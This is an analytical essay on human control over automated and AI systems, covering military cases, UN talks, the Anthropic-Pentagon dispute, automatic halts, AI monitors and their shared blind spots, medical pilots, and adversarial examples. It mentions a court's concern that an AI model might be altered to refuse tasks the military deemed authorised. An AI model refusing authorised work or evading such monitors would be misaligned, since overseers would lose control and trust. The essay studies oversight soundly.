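On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's inquiry, which recovered the data from Aegis, the ship's combat system.

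The recorded data correctly showed an aircraft climbing steadily inside a commercial air corridor and sending a civilian identification code. Crew members nevertheless told the captain that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. One operator had picked up a military code, probably from a different aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The inquiry concluded that the crew, under stress and expecting an attack, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that expectation.

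Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning that the aircraft was a possible threat. He was also directing the fight with the gunboats and had little opportunity to check what his crew told him. The Navy's finding that the equipment worked calls for caution because the Navy was investigating itself, but the finding also attributed the error to its own sailors.

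Rogers was fully in the loop, with the authority to hold fire and more time than a C-RAM operator has. He would presumably not have fired on an aircraft he knew to be an airliner. But the ship's screens, reports and routines did not convey this decisive fact to him, so in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms the arrangement did not track it. The case also counts against assuming that human interpretation is the safe part of the system, because people interpreted the aircraft as diving when the computer had recorded it climbing.

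### The Patriot shootdowns

On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British inquiry found that the Patriot's software had misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria for this class were very broad because they had to cover many different missiles from around the world. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, so the aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic challenge. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so its operators lacked the wider picture of which aircraft were flying where.

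The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had focused on recognising general threats and had barely prepared them for false alarms. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

On April 2 another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The software had misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), the American defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts that an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready without meaning to fire. The unit was in automatic mode, so readying the launchers caused the system to fire.

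A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. The designers had expected heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the Patriots faced nine ballistic missile attacks while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of its alarms would have been false. Trusting every alarm therefore works much worse when there are few missiles and many friendly aircraft than it does under heavy missile attack.

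The people who most influenced what happened to the Tornado had therefore acted long before that minute, when they wrote the classification criteria, designed the training and sent the battery into action without its communications equipment. Tracing requires that at least one of them understood how these choices would work together. If none did, there was no meaningful human control, and blaming the crew would not restore it. The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control, and recognised that this would require new software, displays and training.

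### Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner *Local Call* on Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. His account relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects in the early part of the war. One officer described handling dozens of targets a day and spending about 20 seconds on each before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

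According to the same report, the military had checked a sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was right about 90 percent of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review the list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. Checking whether the target was a man would catch very few of the 3,700, because a policeman or a militant's brother would also pass.

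The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it does not use an artificial intelligence system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the tool as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that its analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the requirements of international law and its own rules. Outsiders cannot check either account. Even if the rules require analysts to examine each target, officers could still have spent only 20 seconds on it.

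Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) treats Lavender as support for choosing targets, which should not automatically be equated with an autonomous weapon. Lavender did not fire anything itself, so a treaty confined to weapons that attack without human intervention might not cover such systems. Article 36's test would still apply, because it depends on what information the operator had about each attack. If the officers' account is accurate, operators had very little, and automation bias could only have made matters worse.

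### Whether sensor data can identify a legitimate target

More time would not necessarily have solved the problem. In *Algorithmic warfare and the reinvention of accuracy* (2020), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman argues that the military's language confuses a weapon's precision with the legitimacy of its target. Better guidance helps a weapon hit what someone aimed it at, but it does not help determine whether that person or object was a legitimate target.

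Under the laws of war, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Fighters gain protection when they surrender or when wounds put them out of action. Both rules depend on what people are doing and what it means in the circumstances. A sensor can detect a man with a rifle beside a road, but he could be a fighter, a shepherd guarding his animals or a guest on his way to a wedding where people fire into the air. Suchman concludes that machines cannot use sensor data to make the distinction the law requires, because it depends on facts about the situation that the data do not contain.

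The Lavender report gives a possible example. Abraham's sources said that the system sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives because their communication patterns resembled those of militants. A larger data set might distinguish some of these groups from militants, but it would still describe whom people resemble, while the legal test depends on what they are doing.

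Suchman's argument is weaker for objects that have only a military use. A missile diving at a ship is a legitimate target whatever else is going on, and radar can usually recognise one, although the Patriot crews' experience shows that the exceptions can be disastrous. Her argument also raises a problem for those who see human review as the remedy, because people can misread sensor data too. In August 2021 American forces in Kabul followed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, by drone for about eight hours. They mistook the water containers he loaded into his car for explosives and killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The people watching the video had far more than 20 seconds to assess it. Suchman could reply that this case supports her, since the analysts also had only sensor data from far away, but then her objection applies to much of remote warfare, automated or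 not.

### Missile defence and the risk of a "flash war"

Armed forces have a good argument for automating missile defence. A radar 20 metres above the sea can first detect a missile flying 5 metres above the water at a distance of about 28 kilometres, because the curve of the earth hides it before then. A missile flying at 1,000 metres a second covers that distance in 28 seconds. A gun with a range of 2 kilometres, used as the last defence, has two seconds to stop it. An attacker may also send several missiles at once, so a crew that had to approve each shot would probably be too slow to protect the ship.

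The directive reflects this by exempting from its senior review operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The crew controls such a weapon by deciding when to switch it on, which directions it may fire in and when to turn it off. The argument is harder to apply to other weapons. A crew has to stop an incoming missile before it hits, but the officers who described Lavender were authorising strikes on people the military often attacked at home at night, with no incoming missile limiting the officers' time to decide.

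*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, describes unpublished targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The doctrine foresees a move from systems in which a person starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems, and it acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

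Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the working group that drafted the original Directive 3000.09, is best known for his warning about what happens when both sides reason this way. He compares automated forces with the trading programs of the 2010 Flash Crash, which reacted to one another in ways their owners had not foreseen. Suppose two hostile navies patrol the same strait with armed drones. One drone mistakes an enemy drone's sharp turn for an attack and fires, the other side's drones return fire, and the commanders learn of the battle only after it is over. Scharre calls this a "flash war". An automatic five-second pause stopped the market's fall, but no authority above two enemy states could impose a similar pause on their forces.

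This is an argument from analogy, and so far no war has started in this way. Ships and missiles take minutes or hours to move, while share orders take microseconds, so commanders might still contain a clash after the first shots. The danger is greater where the forces are already close together, and in cyberspace, where distance hardly matters. Wiener's remark that a machine need only be faster than its supervisors applies here to two machines with different supervisors, who may not be in contact with each other. This risk also weakens the case for matching an enemy's speed, because each side may gain an advantage by removing its own delays, but both may lose the chance to correct a mistake.

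### The United Nations talks

States have discussed these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines and blinding lasers. They agreed on a first mandate in 2013 and held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal group of governmental experts then took over. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

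By early 2026 delegates were discussing drafts with the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the flexibility of the US directive with the campaigners' word "control". Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on the talks, recorded one delegation's demand to prohibit systems that allow neither such judgement and control nor meaningful human control. The experts' chair told a preparatory meeting of the United Nations that they had adopted their final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. The report contained elements for a possible international instrument but left open whether the instrument would be binding.

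The treaty's members took up the matter in Geneva from November 16 at a review conference, which they hold every five years. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign organisations asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. The talks ran overnight into November 21, but the states did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that more than 100 states wanted a treaty, but Russia obstructed stronger limits and the United States did not support binding rules.

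The conference instead gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, pointing out that 163 states had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. The General Assembly votes by majority, so supporters could pursue a treaty there without Russian or American consent, but the treaty would not bind states that did not join.

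### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute over a software contract brought the question of human control before a US court in 2026. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, had supplied the US military under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told the company to drop all restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

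Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that autonomous weapons may prove critical for national defence, but that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He added that such weapons cannot exercise the judgment of trained troops and need guardrails that do not yet exist. A perfectly reliable model would resolve much of Amodei's objection, but not Article 36's, which concerns who makes the moral judgment.

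The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons but wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The department held that private companies should not constrain military action. This argument has some force, because a supplier's contract is an odd place to settle a question of war. But Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, so a promise to stay within the law does not rule them out. A presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update that policy, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. Tan (2026) observed in July, in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, that even the basic term remains in dispute.

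After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies on February 27 to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts. On August 27 the district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The judge noted that the restrictions had only ever been contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the military used Claude.

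On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different statute. According to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to refuse tasks the military considered authorised. The judges saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the statute did not require bad intent. The dissenting judge thought the statute did require it, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

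The rulings concern retaliation and procurement and leave open how much human control a weapon needs. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government urged the court on November 18 to refuse.

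## The case for setting limits in advance instead of reviewing each decision

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon limited in advance how the military could use Claude, though the company had no technical means of enforcing those terms. Many engineers and some legal scholars think such limits protect people better than a reviewer who checks each decision, provided software enforces the limits. On this view, people should choose the goals, limits and tests, let the system run within those limits, and judge it by its overall record.

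### Why a person at each decision may not help

Some protective actions work only because nobody has to approve them. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead of a car that is travelling at 40 mph and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers almost 27 metres before braking and hits the pedestrian at about 37 mph. An automatic system that starts braking after 0.3 seconds stops the car more than four metres short of the pedestrian. Waiting for the driver's approval would remove this advantage.

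Machines also apply a rule the same way every time, while people vary. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) gives the example of the US federal sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a very simple algorithm. The guidelines bound judges until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Differences between judges then rose sharply and almost doubled in some places. According to one study Huq cites, a defendant could get six more months in prison just because the case went to a harsh judge.

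Consistency is valuable only if the rule is good. Huq accepts that differences in sentencing do not alone prove that a system is flawed, and a bad rule harms everyone it covers. The face-matching software used by British police, for example, produced far more false matches for Black women than for white women at the same threshold. But testers can find a consistent fault from its pattern, and one correction then fixes it everywhere, which is much easier than correcting the habits of 50 judges.

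People may also achieve more by improving the system than by checking its outputs. The 20 reviewers who sample 400 of 6,000 decisions an hour come across only about eight of the 120 errors. If they instead spend a week finding and correcting a fault that causes a quarter of the errors, they prevent 30 an hour for as long as the software runs. This works only when many errors share a cause; otherwise, someone has to review individual decisions.

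Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, has proposed moving oversight from individual reviewers to institutions. Huq points out that people already shape almost every automated decision by choosing the data and the goal, so he thinks the dispute is mainly about when people should be involved.

### Fixed limits and automatic halts

A fixed operating limit defines what a system may do, and software blocks everything else or hands it to a person. A limit might confine a driverless car to mapped streets or a trading program to a maximum position. The limit has to be connected to something that enforces it. Knight Capital had a $2 million limit on the account where its losses built up in 2012, but exceeding it did not stop the trading.

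Utah has tried such limits on prescription renewals, using software from Doctronic. PYMNTS's *Utah Tests Allowing AI to OK Prescription Refills Without Physician Signoff* describes rules that clinicians write in advance, covering the type of medicine, the length of treatment, whether the patient has been taking it as directed, and warning signs such as a bad reaction or a missed appointment. The software can renew a prescription if the request meets the rules, and any other request goes to a person. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the software from issuing new prescriptions, changing a treatment plan or handling addictive drugs.

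An automatic halt lets a system run until some measurement crosses a set limit. US stock exchanges have a rule of this kind called "limit up, limit down". Regulators approved it in 2012, two years after the Flash Crash, according to Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ*. The rule bans trades in a share at prices too far above or below its average price over the previous five minutes. The permitted distance depends on the type of share, according to FINRA's *Guardrails for Market Volatility*.

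The website of the LULD Plan, the agreement under which the exchanges operate the rule, gives an example with a price of $25.00 and limits 5 percent below and above it, at $23.75 and $26.25. If the five-minute average has not yet had time to move, a sudden fall in such a share might go as follows.

| Time | Lowest price any seller will accept | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | $25.00 | Trading is normal |
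| 10:00:08 | $24.10 | Trading continues, because the price is within the limits |
| 10:00:12 | $23.75 | The price reaches the lower limit and a 15-second countdown starts |
| 10:00:27 | $23.75 | Some of the shares on offer at the limit remain unsold, so the exchange pauses trading for five minutes |
| 10:05:27 | None | Trading resumes, or the exchange extends the pause by five minutes |

If buyers take all the shares on offer at $23.75 within the 15 seconds, or the sellers withdraw them, there is no pause.

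The rule works without anyone knowing why the price fell. People chose the percentage, the countdown length and the pause length in advance. The pause then gives them five minutes to investigate, which they would not have during a crash that lasts half a second. The rule also applies to every trader at once, unlike the separate pauses that left sellers with few buyers in the Flash Crash.

But the rule doesn't stop a slow fall. If a share loses half a percent a minute, the five-minute average falls with it, and the price never reaches the lower limit. After half an hour the share is down about 15 percent without a pause in trading. People can revise the settings when they prove unsuitable. For example, the exchanges later proposed, in the 23rd amendment to the LULD Plan, to put almost all exchange-traded products into one category.

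An automatic halt must also be safe. Most investors can wait five minutes to trade a share, but a car that stops suddenly in a fast lane creates a new danger.

### Delays, samples and monitors

When an action is hard to undo, a delay can give people more time to intervene without requiring anyone to review every case. Suppose a welfare agency's software cancels 1,000 benefits a week. The agency could hold each cancellation for 14 days and write to the recipient first. If 50 people object, staff have 50 cases to read instead of 1,000, and each includes information from the person who knows most about it. However, some people with good grounds to object will not open the letter or will not understand it. Delay also doesn't work when the response must be immediate, as with an incoming missile.

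Auditors can estimate how often a system goes wrong by checking a random sample of its decisions. Suppose they check 400 of a day's 48,000 decisions and find eight errors. The best estimate of the error rate is 2 percent, and the true rate is probably between 1 and 4 percent. If they find no errors, a rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of cases checked, so the true rate is probably below 0.75 percent. Sampling can easily miss rare faults. A fault that affects one decision in 10,000 would occur about five times a day, but a sample of 400 would have only a 4 percent chance of including a case. Auditors can improve their chances by sampling more heavily where errors would do the most damage, or by testing the system on cases with known answers. Huq distinguishes audits that examine a program's code from those that observe its behaviour in use.

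An automated monitor is a program that checks every action another program takes and sends the suspicious ones to a person. Suppose a system takes 100,000 actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor that catches 90 percent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the others would send reviewers about 590 cases a day, 90 of them harmful. Reviewers could spend far more time on each case than if they had to read all 100,000, but about five in six cases would be false alarms, and the monitor would miss ten harmful actions.

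Emre Kazim, co-founder of the AI governance company Holistic AI, argues for this arrangement in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It's time for AI to oversee AI* (2026). He wants people to set the thresholds, decide when the system must halt or request help, and answer for the results. He also wants the monitor to be independent of the system it watches, and its actions to be logged and reversible. Kazim dismisses weekly reviews and sampled audits as too slow for systems that change constantly. He has a commercial interest in this view, and his objection holds only for finding individual failures quickly. Without sampling some of the cases a monitor lets through, nobody can know how many failures it misses.

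### Utah's prescribing pilot

On October 5, 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot that combines several of these methods. Nolla Health, a New York company, offers adults an app that prescribes acne treatments. Patients scan their faces and give their medical history. The software then scores the acne, chooses a treatment and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. The app can prescribe only eight medicines, all applied to the skin, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The pilot excludes patients who have severe acne, are pregnant or have a weakened immune system, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*.

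Physicians review less as the pilot grows:

| Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription, before it goes out |
| Next 400 | Every prescription, in weekly reviews after it has gone out |
| After that | At least 10 percent of prescriptions, once a month |

Physicians also see cases that the software refers to them because it is uncertain, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. Nolla must tell the state about harmful reactions within 24 hours and disclose how often the reviewing doctors agree with its software.

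The first stage can reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. By a statistical rule of thumb, 100 prescriptions without a serious error would be compatible with an error rate of up to 3 percent, and 500 with a rate of up to 0.6 percent. Nolla says its software agreed with doctors in more than 96 percent of cases in internal tests. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, its chief medical adviser mentions over 10,000 cases tested beforehand. The 96 percent figure measures agreement with doctors, not accuracy. At that rate, doctors would disagree with about four of the first 100 prescriptions, and someone would need to work out who was right.

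According to news reports, the stages depend on the number of patients. HealthDay reports that two other Utah pilots have a stricter condition, which requires companies to get regulators' written approval before they reduce human oversight. That condition is better because regulators can withhold approval if the results are poor, while a patient count rises whatever the results.

John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, doubts that AI tools can meet the standards for practising medicine on their own. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, replies that acne creams carry little risk, since the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. This is a good reason to start with acne, but it also means success would be little evidence of how the system would handle riskier drugs. Nolla is exploring birth control, where overlooking a patient's history of blood clots could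 be fatal. The Utah Department of Commerce says its agreements with companies are not endorsements of their technology. It can also tighten the limits. After the state's medical licensing board complained that nobody had consulted it about Doctronic, Utah kept that pilot but removed two drugs from its list.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's driverless taxis have a much longer record, having driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports the company's calculation that they had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82 percent. These figures imply about 185 such crashes for Waymo and 1,025 for human drivers.

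The figure for human drivers is an estimate. Waymo takes police reports and mileage from the areas where it operates, then applies a 32 percent correction because people do not report every minor injury crash. Without the correction, the difference would be smaller, but Waymo's cars would still have had roughly three-quarters fewer injury crashes.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, independently reached a similar result. It examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68 percent lower than the human rate of 4.06, and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81 percent lower. The overall crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample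 was small, it was 4 percent higher, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*.

These results are good evidence that Waymo's service, on the streets where it runs, injures fewer people than average human driving. They do not show that it is safer than a sober and attentive driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. The roads may also differ. Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes in the institute's study were on streets with limits under 25 mph, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's cars also often travel between rides with no passengers who could be injured.

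Neither study covers motorways, and Waymo says it has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles. At that rate, there would be only about three deaths over the whole distance Waymo has driven. The figures also don't cover other companies, which don't have to publish their mileage.

Waymo's record shows that a system can do well when nobody approves each manoeuvre. It cannot show how much of that performance is due to the limits, such as keeping to mapped areas, and how much is due to better sensors and software. It also does not compare Waymo's cars with the same cars under a human supervisor.

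### When limits, monitors and audits fail

People who set limits in advance can allow only for conditions they have thought of. Uber's software did not properly allow for jaywalkers, and the Patriot's designers had not planned for skies full of friendly aircraft. Human reviewers also do badly in situations nobody prepared them for, as the Patriot crews did. One remedy is to make the system stop or ask for help by default whenever a situation falls outside what its designers tested. But this works only if the system can detect that a situation is unfamiliar, so setting limits in advance does not remove the need for interpretation. A rule against entering closed roads does not help if a car fails to recognise the closure, as when several Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction zone in 2026.

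A monitor may share the blind spots of the system it checks, especially if both learned from similar data. In the example with 100 harmful actions, suppose 40 arise in situations that neither program recognises. The monitor still catches 90 percent of the other 60, or 54, so 46 go through instead of ten. Having a different company run the monitor does not solve this if its software makes the same mistakes. A monitor that uses a different kind of evidence is more promising. The check that Knight lacked is an example, since it only had to compare incoming orders with outgoing ones. People can also share blind spots, as may happen when two reviewers check the same face match.

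Audits usually find a fault after it has hurt someone. Releasing a system in stages limits the number of victims. If a fault harms one person in 100, a trial with 500 people harms about five, while a release to 50,000 harms about 500 before anyone notices. An organisation can also compensate someone for a wrongly refused loan or restore a benefit, but it cannot reverse a death in a mistaken strike. Auditing is therefore a weak substitute for judging beforehand whom to attack.

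### Whether people are owed a human judgment

Some people think certain decisions call for human judgment, even if an automated system would make them with perfect accuracy. Weizenbaum thought this about judges' decisions, and laws that restrict fully automated decisions now exist beyond Europe. Shany, in *From digital rights to international human rights*, finds such restrictions in a Chinese law of 2021 and an African Union treaty that took effect in 2023, and argues that a universal human right is emerging.

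Huq argues that there is no general justification for such a right. He takes the right to mean human review after the machine has classified someone, since people shape every automated system beforehand. He considers a case described by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, in which Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, failed an automated background check and could not get federal housing assistance. Nobody found the error until one conscientious person looked into it.

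He finds the case troubling but asks what a right to review would do across all cases. People with more money or education may be more likely to appeal, some people will appeal without good reason, and reviewers cannot easily tell honest claims from false ones. If a reviewer wrongly grants one applicant housing, a needier family may go without. He also cites studies in which probation officers who overrode risk scores made the predictions less accurate overall. If faulty records caused Taylor's refusal, he would rather correct the records, which would help everyone in the database.

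Huq also doubts that a human decision is always more respectful. A welfare applicant may find it humiliating to be judged by a hurried and perhaps hostile official, and may prefer an impersonal program. He tentatively suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court. He thinks machines are unsuitable where data are thin or a decision has an ethical component, so people would still decide many trials. Cary Coglianese endorses Huq's argument in *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, and expects that people may one day demand a right to machine decisions.

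The philosopher Christine Susienka takes the opposite view in *Bearing the Moral Weight*. She argues that even if a machine always reached the same conclusion as human experts, a person should still make the decision when a court sends someone to prison for life or an insurer refuses to cover a life-saving treatment. That person should understand what the decision means for the particular life affected, and should communicate it. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. It is part of what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, the respect owed to people because they are moral agents. She also fears that officials who hand such decisions to machines will stop asking whether the laws they apply are good ones.

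Her claim covers only some high-stakes decisions, and she would let public debate determine which ones. She excludes vehicles and weapons because people often have no time to take over from them. For the decisions her claim does cover, she sets a demanding standard. She doubts that letting a person override the machine is enough, because people will seldom do so. The loan officer with 45 seconds per file would fall far short of her standard, and Huq would also expect little from that review.

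Susienka overstates her case when she writes that we can learn nothing about an individual from probability. A surgeon deciding whether to operate relies on how similar patients have fared, and the patient would be right to complain if the surgeon ignored this. The argument about respect does not depend on Susienka's claim about probability, however. A defendant may reasonably want a judge whom her story could move, even if that makes sentences less consistent. But the inconsistency also harms other defendants, including those who get six more months because they came before a harsher judge.

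Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to weigh, and that people often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output. If both points are right, it makes more sense to reserve certain decisions for people from the start than to have them check a machine's answer. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the existing right has secured neither accuracy nor dignity, and calls for other legal ways to foster human agency.

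One such way is a right to challenge the result. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for this right in addition to rules set in advance. Someone in Taylor's position could then report that the background check was wrong, and the agency could use the complaint to look for the same fault in other people's records.

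## Whether present systems interpret what they perceive, and why it matters for oversight

People who set limits on a system in advance, or who look into complaints about it afterwards, need some idea of where it is likely to go wrong. That depends partly on whether the system interprets what it perceives, but "interpret" can refer to three different things:

- **Understanding:** whether the scene means anything to the system. This is what Searle's Chinese room is about.
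- **Use of context:** whether the system takes the surroundings into account as a competent person would. A good driver who sees a ball roll into the road slows down, because a child may follow it.
- **Foreseeable errors:** whether a person who knows the system can tell beforehand where it will fail.

### Which of these oversight depends on

Understanding in Searle's sense makes little difference to a supervisor. Two systems that give the same labels to the same images, including the same wrong labels, need the same supervision even if only one understands the images. A lack of understanding may be a reason to bar machines from some decisions, but it does not help in deciding how to supervise a machine.

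The use of context matters more, because it affects how often a system fails and which jobs suit it. Even so, a supervisor cannot tell from an error rate where to look. Suppose two systems each label 10,000 images and get 200 wrong. One system's errors are all among the 500 images taken in fog, so a reviewer who checks those 500 will see every error. The other system's errors follow no known pattern, so a reviewer who checks 500 images will see about ten of them.

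Oversight therefore depends most directly on whether people can foresee the errors. That depends partly on context, because people predict each other's mistakes largely by imagining themselves in the same position. They expect a tired driver to miss a dark figure at the roadside because they might miss it too. This fails with a system that gets its answers from features no person would use. Testing can make up for this if someone thinks of the right conditions to test. People also make errors that nobody expects, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did, but there is far more experience of human error to draw on.

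### Altered images and shortcuts

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that tiny changes to a photograph could make an image classifier mislabel it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy, contains the best-known example. A classifier correctly labelled a picture of a panda with 57.7 percent confidence. After the researchers changed the picture's colour values by about the smallest step the image format could record, the classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence, though a person would see no difference.

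The method works because small changes add up. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 colour values. For each one, the researchers calculated whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would increase the classifier's error, and changed it in that direction. If each change shifts a label's score by only 0.0001, together they shift it by 15, and nobody could foresee the resulting error by looking at the picture.

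A classifier's shortcuts are easier to foresee once someone has found them. In *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin deliberately created one by training a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 pictures in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of its results, including two mistakes, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, and ten of the students trusted it. When the researchers also highlighted the parts of each picture that had most influenced the label, which were mostly snow, only three still did.

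In 2018, John Zech and colleagues found that a network they had trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from different hospitals could also identify almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from. About 34 percent of the X-rays at one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent at another, so the network could score well partly by identifying the hospital. This shortcut would not help it detect pneumonia at a hospital that was not in its training data.

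### Models that answer questions about a picture

These classifiers could only choose from a fixed list of labels, as Uber's software did in Tempe. Since about 2023, widely used AI models have accepted images together with text. Typically, one network converts patches of the image into lists of numbers, and a language model processes them along with the numbers for the words of a question. A user can ask such a model whether the woman with the bicycle is about to cross the road, and then what she would probably do if a horn sounded. The answers are often good, which is evidence that these models use context in ways the older classifiers could not.

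Asking several questions about one picture also makes guesses and shortcuts easier to detect. *MMEvalPro* (2024) found that even when GPT-4o, then a leading model, answered the original question about a picture correctly, it had trouble answering all the related ones, a task human experts found easy.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), the newest large test of this sort, is much broader. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, arranged the questions in 136 families, each with one original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic.

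The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When one correct answer in four tries was enough, all five scored 100 percent. To pass a family of four questions on the consistency test, a model must give 16 correct answers, four to each question. The five models averaged 85.8 percent on this test. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8 percent on a single try and 92.4 percent for consistency, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

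If Astra's errors fell at random, it would pass only about 70 percent of the families (0.978^16 ≈ 0.70), and the gap between its two scores would be larger than it is. Its errors must therefore be concentrated in a few families. This helps a supervisor, because a tester who repeats each question several times has a good chance of finding those families before anyone relies on the model.

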